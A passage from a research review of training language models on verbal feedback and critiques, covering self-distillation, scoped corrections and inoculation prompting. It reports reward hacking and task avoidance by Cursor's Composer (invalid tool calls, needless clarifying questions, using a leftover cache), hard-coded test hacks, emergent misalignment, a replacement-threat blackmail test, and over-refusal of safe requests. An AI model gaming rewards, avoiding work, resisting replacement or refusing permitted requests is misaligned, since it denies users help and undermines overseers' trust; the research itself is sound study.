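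Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well on the logic puzzles and on mathematics. This comparison changes only the feedback, so it is good evidence that explanations help. But the explanations came from a much stronger model and could contain knowledge the learner lacked. An ordinary user's complaint might help less. The gains were also far smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

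### What users write after a bad answer

Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations with real users from WildFeedback, a selection of chatbot conversations that contain signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. The conversations included about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. Nobody had rated the answers or marked their faults. Older OpenAI models had written the answers, so the student model learned from complaints about another model's mistakes.

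The table shows the results on tests of chat quality, following format rules, mathematics and coding, creative writing, and general knowledge.

| | Chat | Format rules | Maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Trained on selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Trained on random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
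| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Trained on selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on everything, including abilities that few complaints would have addressed. The smaller one improved much more at chat but got worse at mathematics and coding. Training on random conversations, most of which contain less feedback, brought smaller gains and a slight loss in mathematics and coding. Training the smaller model only to imitate the logged answers made it much worse on four of the five tests, so its gains did not come from copying them.

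The damage is limited partly because irrelevant messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. When the user asked for a formal rewrite, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative advantages. A thumbs-down would have applied the same signal to both the greeting and the project details.

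These experiments mainly compare the trained model with the same model before this training, not with one trained on ratings of the same conversations. They show that ordinary complaints can improve a model without much harm, but not how much better complaints work than thumbs-down clicks. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. It also doesn't sort feedback by whether a request, such as the one for formal wording, should become a default.

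The same technique can adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon changed its style to match.

### One faulty turn in a long coding session

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used self-distillation in a commercial model. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) described training a coding agent on sessions that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose the agent makes 300 tool calls, and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist. The agent gets an error message, continues, and finishes the task. The reward for finishing hardly reflects the bad call. If the agent had instead been penalized for not finishing, the penalty would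 also have fallen on the 299 good calls.

For such cases, Cursor inserts a hint into the model's input at the faulty turn. In the company's example, the hint begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists the tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only. Cursor kept the usual reward for the whole session and used hints for behaviours including coding style and how the model communicates with users.

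This feedback both locates the error and explains the correction. The location limits which tokens the update targets directly, and the list of tools determines which alternatives gain the probability that the error loses. The update can still affect other turns and tasks.

Cursor published no test of the hints alone. The company also made the training environments more complex and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model, so Composer 2.5's overall improvement can't be used to measure the effect of the hints. The rest of the training still produced reward hacking. For example, when asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model once recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. Targeted hints can correct only the faults the developer has noticed and chosen to target.

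### A good solver can be a poor teacher

In these examples, the fault was already known because a user had complained, a program had crashed, or Cursor had picked out the bad turn. In many mathematics experiments, researchers instead give the teacher a worked solution without locating the fault, and assume the teacher will recognize where the student's attempt departs from the solution. An October 2026 audit by Qiu and Agarwal, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested that assumption on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

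Having the solution made the teacher much better at solving problems. On problems that each model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, accuracy rose from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. The teacher also became better at continuing from a passage that contained an error, with the 8-billion-parameter model reaching a valid solution 88.5% of the time, up from 63%.

Seeing the worked solution did not make the models much better at recognizing errors. Qiu and Agarwal took 200 attempts for each model, cut each attempt off once before the first error and once after it, and asked the model whether each passage was correct so far. With the worked solution, the models flagged only 13.0–25.5% of the erroneous passages, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they had without it. Some of these failures were answers that the grading software couldn't interpret, which counted as wrong. But a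 model can evidently recover from an error without noticing it, by solving the problem again from the solution. Judges found that a third of the successes on hard problems closely reproduced the solution.

The token-level signal was no better. If it identified mistakes, the teacher and student should disagree more over wrong attempts than over right ones. In most settings, the size of their disagreement predicted whether an attempt was wrong about as well as chance.

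Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with and without the solution in the teacher's input. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, which developers can switch on or off, that makes it write out its reasoning before it answers. The largest gains came when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. In that setup, teachers that saw only the problem trained better students than teachers that also saw the solution. The average advantage over five sets of competition problems was 15.2 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model it was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

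So the student was mainly learning to do without the thinking block what the same model could already do with it. Comparing it only with the untrained model would have made the worked solutions look responsible for the improvement. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) uses a similar control, and according to Qiu and Agarwal's summary, it found that the solution explains only part of the improvement in some settings. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), a student scored 76.8% on AIME 2024 when its teacher was given only the final answer, and 77.3% when the teacher was also given the full reasoning.

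A worked solution can still be useful to a teacher. With thinking on for both teacher and student, standard self-distillation lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points from their starting level. A modified version, which discounts what the teacher could predict from the solution alone, raised them 0.7 to 1.9 points above that level. Hübotter and colleagues had also beaten GRPO on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2% against 66.6%, by showing the teacher the model's own successful attempts.

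The audit's last experiment comes closer to an explained correction. Another model marked the error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher followed the instruction with the help of the worked solution, and the researchers trained the student on the correct repairs. The student became better at predicting such repairs on new questions. But when it had to continue from an erroneous passage by itself, it did no better than a student trained by ordinary self-distillation. Training on repairs alone reduced competition accuracy by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the larger one. This was a small pilot, with only 25 and 20 test questions, and the untrained models already got 86–92% of them right.

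*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may teach nothing. Suppose a student model must write ten binary digits that are all the same, and it currently chooses each at random. It succeeds in 2 of 1,024 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. The student would always succeed if it followed this advice throughout. But the last digit is 0 in half of the attempts and 1 in the other half, and the student doesn't have access to it while writing the earlier digits. On average, the teacher therefore recommends each digit half the time, which matches what the student already does, so training changes nothing.

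### What a critique adds to a solution

The audit tested worked solutions in mathematics, not complaints from people. A worked solution shows how to solve the problem, but it is the same whatever the student wrote, so somebody has to compare it with the student's attempt to find where the attempt failed. A complaint like "I said YES or NO only" is the result of such a comparison.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested that difference directly. They gave the teacher either a worked solution or a critique that quoted the faulty sentences and explained each fault. They then measured how much the teacher's predictions changed just after the first error in an attempt, compared with error-free passages in the same attempt. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B in standard deviations. A useful teacher changes its predictions more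 at the error, so the "reaction" figure should be positive. It also makes the student's wrong text less likely, so the "wrong text" figure should be negative.

| Added to the teacher's input | Logic puzzles: reaction | Logic puzzles: wrong text | Hard maths: reaction | Hard maths: wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
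| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The critics had the same worked solution that the teacher received in the first row. The critique added the result of searching for the error, which is difficult for a small model. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a real error in 57–67% of attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18–21%.

The researchers also tested the critiques' quotations and reasons separately. The quotation contributed more to making the teacher react at the right place, while the reason contributed more to making the wrong text less likely. On the logic puzzles, the shift against the wrong text was −0.47 with the reason alone and −0.16 with the quotation alone. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher received only the quotation, the wrong text became more likely, by 0.21. This suggests that highlighting a sentence is not enough for self-distillation,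 since the model can't see from the highlight what is wrong. Methods that directly penalize a marked sentence avoid this problem because the developer decides that the sentence should become less likely.

Maniparambil and colleagues have so far trained on critiques only at a small scale, with 320 puzzles and 100 updates. Training on critiques led to higher accuracy on unfamiliar problems than GRPO or training on worked solutions did. Critiques written by the model itself produced most of the gain that the stronger critic's critiques did.

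Agents that act over many turns show a similar pattern. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared 16 kinds of teacher input. Among short hints, those that analysed mistakes and suggested strategies usually worked better than plain summaries of a solution. Complete records of a successful attempt generally worked better still, especially if they included what the agent had observed at each step. The teacher's success rate with the extra input did not reliably predict how much the student would learn, because the teacher could sometimes copy the final action. A better predictor was how much more the input reduced the likelihood of the student's mistakes than that of the student's other steps. This measure correlated positively with the student's improvement in all nine combinations of model and task, though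 only weakly in some.

The audit still has two implications for human complaints. A vague complaint such as "this is wrong" leaves the model to find the fault, which the models in the audit did badly even when shown the solution. Also, improvement after training on complaints doesn't prove that the complaints caused it. Removing the complaint would be a poor control in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, because the teacher and student would then be identical and the student would have nothing to learn. A better control would replace the complaint with a message from an unrelated conversation, as Maniparambil and colleagues did with critiques when they measured the teacher's reactions.

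### When the teacher knows too much

Giving the teacher more information can also affect how the student reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems with and without a full solution in its input. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared an average of 183 times per answer without the solution and 9 times with it. Answers written with the solution were also about a seventh as long.

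The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers of each sort. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, but fell to 20.2% after training on the answers written with a solution in view. Those answers were confident because the model could see the solution when it wrote them. Training on them taught it to write with the same confidence when it had no solution, so it lost the habit of checking for mistakes.

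SDPO with full solutions had the same effect, reducing the model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the detailed reasoning from the solutions reduced the harm, but in chemistry SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a narrow range of familiar problems without expressing doubt, but needs to express it on unfamiliar ones. Hübotter and colleagues had presented SDPO's short answers as a benefit, but they may help only on problems like those in training.

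*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the same extra information helped ordinary instruction-tuned models but made models that already reason at length up to 17% worse in relative terms. The student can also learn to act as if it has information that only the teacher was given. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), trained models sometimes referred to "the given solution" when they had been given only a question.

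A critique usually reveals much less of the answer than a worked solution does. If Kim and colleagues are right that the harm grows with how much the teacher knows, critiques should do less damage to a model's reasoning. They may even encourage the model to check its work. On the logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues looked at the points after an error where the teacher's predictions changed most. When the teacher had a critique, its most likely next word was one like "Wait" or "But" 23.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% after error-free passages. When it had a worked solution, the figure was 4.9% in both cases. But these measurements describe the teacher, and a student trained on its predictions might not keep the habit.

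## Keeping a correction from changing unrelated answers

People who explain a correction say what should change, but often not which prompts the change should apply to. A programmer who tells a chatbot to stop explaining its code probably still wants an explanation when asking about relativity. Written feedback can therefore have side effects too, even when the model interprets the wording correctly.

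### One request about Python

*RLVF* (reinforcement learning from verbal feedback; Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how to keep a correction from changing unrelated answers. In one example, a user wants only a code snippet in reply to specific Python questions. The researchers sort prompts into three groups.

| Group | Example | Desired effect |
|---|---|---|
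| In-scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python. | Only code |
| Near-scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | No change |
| Out-of-scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | No change |

Near-scope prompts are the harder test of whether a model applies a correction only where it should, because they share words or a subject with the feedback. If the model answers the question about Julia with a code snippet, it has learned to respond to the word "Python" rather than to a request for code.

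The researchers' method, C3PO, builds its own training data from the one sentence of feedback. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the feedback might apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. The out-of-scope prompts come from a public collection. The model in training, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answers all of them, and then revises only its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. The loss is

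$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}})+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, with the revised answer preferred to the original. The other two average $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's original answers, so they grow if training makes those answers less likely. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly the loss penalizes this. Unlike a KL penalty, C3PO penalizes change only on prompts where no change was requested.

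Stephan and colleagues scored each new answer from −1 to 1 by how much better it followed the feedback than the original model's answer to the same prompt. They used simple rules to score answers for 14 of the 100 pieces of feedback and GPT-4 for the rest. For in-scope prompts, they averaged the scores. For near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, they averaged the absolute values, because a shift in either direction is unwanted. The overall score is the mean of the in-scope average and one minus the average change on the other prompts.

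| Method | Adherence in scope | Change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, no training | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

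In the first row, the model was shown the feedback and told to apply it only where relevant, but it still changed many other answers. A model that ignores the feedback and changes nothing scores 0.50 overall, and DPO without the two restraining terms scored lower than that.

The paper's abstract says C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30%, but the table implies a larger reduction. Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced change in answers outside the correction's scope by 0.35 on the scale, a relative reduction of 70%, but it followed the correction somewhat less within that scope.

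The scores have several limitations. Outside the feedback's scope, they are averaged as absolute values, which counts random variation as change. Scores of +0.4 and −0.4 would average to 0.4 there but to zero in scope, where signs are kept, so part of C3PO's 0.15 may be chance. The scores also measure only the quality that the feedback mentioned. If a model stopped explaining its code and also got worse at arithmetic, they would not show the decline in arithmetic. Finally, GPT-4, rather than the person who gave the feedback, decided where each piece applied.

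Constraining the model too tightly on unrelated prompts can also weaken the correction. When the researchers made the model match the original's full set of token probabilities on those prompts, instead of only keeping its original answers likely, it followed the feedback much less well where the feedback applied. They also combined two corrections by training each separately and adding the parameter changes together. Over ten such pairs, the model followed both corrections about as well as it had followed each alone, with no extra change elsewhere.

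### Sorting fixes from refinements

C3PO starts from a clear written rule. Ordinary users, however, mix corrections, preferences and new requests in one message, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for learning from such messages doesn't separate them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) adds this separation with a system called SLIFT.

Suppose someone reads the answer about the atmosphere and replies that the third gas is argon, that a kitchen analogy would help, and that they would also like a poem about autumn. SLIFT has the model split the message into separate points. It then classifies each point while looking only at the original question and that point:

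- A point is a *null* if it doesn't describe a compatible property of an answer to the question. The poem is a separate request, so it trains nothing.
- A point is a *fix* if every fully valid answer must satisfy it. An answer that doesn't name argon is wrong.
- Any other point is a *spec*, an optional refinement. A good answer can do without the kitchen analogy.

Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be the set of fully valid answers to question $x$, and $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ the set of those that also satisfy point $c$. The point is a fix if the two sets are equal, and a refinement if the second is smaller but not empty. The model is instructed not to treat a user's later request for something as evidence that the original question required it. "I said YES or NO only" is a fix, because the question had asked for a YES or NO. The request for only Python snippets is a refinement, because a correct program with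 an explanation still answers the question.

Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points it found in real users' messages as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as nulls. If it sorted them correctly, the refinements and nulls, about four-fifths of the points, gave no reason to adopt a new default.

SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. The first learns the fixes by self-distillation, with a second term that holds it near the original model:

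$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$$

Here $p$ is the probability distribution of the model in training, $q$ that of the original model with the fixes in its input, and $b$ that of the original model without them. The sum is smallest when $p$ is proportional to $q^{2/3}b^{1/3}$. In the gas example, where an explanation raised argon's probability from 30% to 90%, the training target would be about 78%. Where the fix makes no difference to a token, $q$ equals $b$, and both terms are smallest when $p$ matches the old probabilities. Unlike C3PO, this restraint applies only to answers that received a fix and uses no examples from unrelated prompts.

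The second adapter reads the question and the first adapter's draft, then either keeps the draft or writes brief instructions for improving it, which the first adapter follows once. Its training examples include an instruction only if something in the question or draft makes it relevant, so a past user's liking for kitchen analogies does not justify an instruction to use one.

The table shows results for Ministral3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. MemoryBench tests learning from simulated feedback. IFEval tests how well the model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 tests its chat quality. Both were run after the model was trained on 15,000 real interactions.

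| | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Fixes only | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fixes and refinements both made defaults | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| SLIFT without examples of keeping the draft | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Self-distillation on the unsorted messages scored 48.7 on MemoryBench, slightly below the untrained model. SLIFT also barely changed general knowledge and reasoning. Both models that Li and colleagues trained stayed within 0.17 points of their original scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The second adapter edited about 13% of answers on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro.

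These results are stronger evidence that selective refinement helps than that refinements become bad defaults. Making every refinement a default worked about as well as discarding the refinements. Applying them selectively produced the gain, though part of it may come from giving the model a second pass at its answer. The best evidence that overapplying refinements does harm is in the last row, where a model trained without examples of leaving a draft alone followed instructions less well than before any training. But none of these tests measures how often a refinement appears where it doesn't belong. MMLU-Pro grades only the chosen option, so an irrelevant kitchen analogy wouldn't lower the score.

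### Asking for the fault during training

An explanation can also keep a fault in the training answers from spreading to unrelated answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed it for the test. This time the model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals.

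The way imitation updates a model suggests why. Like a penalty, imitation pushes a token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 after an English question, the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, which leaves little pressure to change what the model does by default. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation and tested it by first teaching another model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob." worked about as well as the explicit instruction. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

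The method also reduced emergent misalignment, an extreme side effect in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added to the training examples, the model gave far fewer of those answers but still learned to write insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against reward hacking in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote correct programs more often and hacked less often than when they didn't. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack.

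Both teams' controls suggest that the effect depends on what the training prompt says, and not only on the model tying everything it learned to a fixed prompt. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code test, a nearly identical prompt that did not mention the coding errors did not help. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse. But the method is sensitive to wording. In a test of agreement with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made it far less effective.

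Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that, before training, most strongly brings out the behaviour. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it worked (0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, no prompt brought out any hacking, so the prompts couldn't be compared this way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompts for harmful advice, possibly because the untrained models refused to follow them. Both 2025 papers studied imitation, not reinforcement learning from ratings.

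The behaviour also remains in the model. Tan and colleagues could bring the malicious answers back with system prompts that were about writing code but didn't ask for malice. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that harmless prompts, and even prompts that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt, can act as triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the original instruction often still brings out misaligned behaviour. The hidden-state study found that the strongest triggers were those whose internal representations were most similar to the inoculation prompt's, and that this similarity predicted their strength better than comparisons of the text did. Inoculation therefore makes the behaviour appear in fewer situations, but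 the developer can't easily tell which prompts will still trigger it.

### Whether a reason narrows or widens the lesson

Giving a model a reason for a lesson can also make it apply the lesson far beyond the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on invented documents about how an AI model should behave. The first copy's documents justified certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by the value of affordable things, while the second's justified them by a liking for American culture. Both copies then learned these preferences from the same conversations. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions.

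The training examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Both reasons broadened what the training taught, in different directions, because each applied to many cases besides cheese. A reason with few other applications might keep the lesson narrow, but the cheese experiment didn't test one.

The researchers also compared three versions of a document containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. In the tests, the model was in charge of a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could use harmful means to prevent this. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such twisting fell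 from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Because the two longer versions were the same length, this is good evidence that giving reasons helps more than just adding text, at least for this fault.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published three days later, makes a broader case. It measures how often Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices in three staged dilemmas, including one that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone.

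| Training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues argue from such results that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense, and that demonstrations alone are often not enough. The measurements fit that view but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers produced the answers in the third row by giving the model extra instructions about honesty and transparency, which they removed before training. For the advice, Claude rewrote each response to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. The rate was 19% without this rewriting. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself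 as well as the reasons for it, and the experiment didn't test the same advice with the reasons deleted. The researchers call the effect of ethical reasoning a hypothesis.

Their experiments also show the opposite failure to the one in the Python example, a correction that applies too narrowly. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the measured rate of harmful choices but didn't improve results on separate, broader checks. Training on the advice set, which resembled the test much less, produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment.

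### What a test of scope needs

A useful test must measure the intended change on new prompts the correction should affect, and check for unintended changes on prompts it shouldn't, both closely related and unrelated. Unrelated prompts alone aren't enough, because a model can answer questions about Haiti as before while answering every question about Python with a code snippet, even when none is needed. The test should also include general tasks and score more than the quality named in the feedback, because closely related prompts alone can miss damage to unrelated abilities.

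Near prompts vary in how closely they resemble the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measures leakage with no system prompt and with five kinds of system prompt: irrelevant, negated, from a neighbouring subject, sharing keywords with the inoculation prompt, and sharing its structure. A variant called stratified inoculation leaked less than the ordinary method in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences could be due to chance. In the tests on harmful advice, even this variant leaked most with prompts that shared the structure, which an average over all prompts would have hidden.

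Comparisons between methods should account for how well each one taught the correction, because a correction the model barely learns has few side effects. In Stephan and colleagues' table, the method that changed other answers least also had one of the lowest scores on prompts the correction was meant to cover. Sampling the original model twice on the same prompts would show how much of the apparent change is due to chance.

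To test how a reason changes what a model learns from a correction, researchers would have to keep the correction fixed and vary only the reason. They could train one model on "Only code, please" and another on "Only code, please, because I paste it straight into my editor". The reason could lead the model to apply the correction only to code that someone will paste, or to extend it to C++. To score the results, they would also have to ask the user whether the correction applies to C++, since this isn't clear from either message.

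## Penalties that teach a model to avoid the task

A model can avoid a penalty for bad answers by giving better answers or by not answering. Training favours one or the other depending on the reward for not answering, which developers sometimes set by accident. Cursor described two such accidents in a coding model that learns from its users' reactions.

### Training on live reactions

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 26, 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that coding models usually train in simulated environments, where the user is much harder to imitate than the computer. Cursor therefore also trains its model, Composer, on real sessions.

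Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version of the model. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's parameters and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version in training. The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

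In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error. The first figure is also ambiguous, because a model can raise it by writing better code or by attempting fewer difficult edits.

### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

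Cursor's Composer model uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples never earned a negative reward. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the problem.

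Discarding an example can favour the behaviour in it. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and contributes nothing to the update. Training makes real attempts less likely and other responses more likely, so the broken call can become more common without ever earning a reward. GRPO would weaken this effect if it compared real attempts only with one another, but a live user normally sees just one attempt.

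In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by writing no code. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published the new version.

This repair is harder than the one for broken calls, which a developer can always penalize because they are never useful. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, and a heavy penalty on them would encourage the model to edit code before it knows what the user wants. The reward needs a point after which asking more questions no longer increases it. According to Jackson and colleagues, their original reward function had no such point because of a quirk.

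Cursor argues that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users object when the model doesn't do its job, whereas a simulation records a higher score. That is true only if the objections affect the reward. In this case, Cursor found the problem by tracking how often the model edited code.

The reward for edits was also fairly targeted. It depended on the code and not on the whole reply, so questions were exempt. A judgement of the completed task would have covered a session in which the model only asked questions, but it would have been harder to trace to a particular action. Cursor expects more judgements of that kind as its agents work for hours before the user returns. The hints it later used to train Composer 2.5 also leave less room for avoidance, because they indicate what the model should do instead.

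### When declining pays

A short calculation shows when avoiding a task earns more than attempting it. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1, a failed one costs $c$, and declining earns 0. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

This is positive only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Cost of failure, $c$ | Chance of success at which attempting breaks even |
|---|---|
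| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 3 for failure, a model that would succeed 60% of the time averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 per attempt. It scores better by declining, even though it would usually have been right.

Declining can also have its own reward, $d$. The condition for attempting the task then becomes

$$p>\frac{c+d}{1+c}$$

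Cursor's fix for broken calls corresponds to setting $d=-c$, which lowers the break-even point to zero. A broken call now receives the same penalty as a failed attempt, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A developer might choose a smaller penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 1 for a bad edit and 0.2 for a question, editing has the higher expected reward once the chance of success exceeds 40%.

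Cursor had used this arithmetic deliberately the year before in Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward was more complicated and also depended on the suggestion's size.

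The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The suggestions Tab stopped making were mostly ones that users would have rejected. The training was meant to teach this avoidance, because unwanted suggestions interrupt the programmer and withholding one does little harm.

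### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can create the same incentive. Suppose a helpful answer scores +1, a harmful answer scores −9 and a refusal scores 0. The model gets 100 requests that look alike to it, and answering would be helpful for 85 of them and harmful for 15. Answering all of them scores an average of 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5 per request, so the model does better by refusing all 100.

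That may be the right choice if a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a helpful one is good and nothing distinguishes the requests, but it is an unwanted side effect if the model could have told them apart and instead learned to react to alarming words.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this in models that are now old. They wrote 250 safe questions that sounded unsafe, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for comparison. They counted a response as a partial refusal if it both refused and answered.

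| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 warned about illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. But more than half of Llama 2's full refusals were due to its system prompt, the standing instructions it was given. Without that prompt, it still fully refused 14% of safe requests. Those refusals probably came from training, though the test can't show whether the model learned them from penalties or by imitating examples of refusals. Mistral rarely refused safe requests when it had no safety prompt, but it was also poorly calibrated,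 because it complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested.

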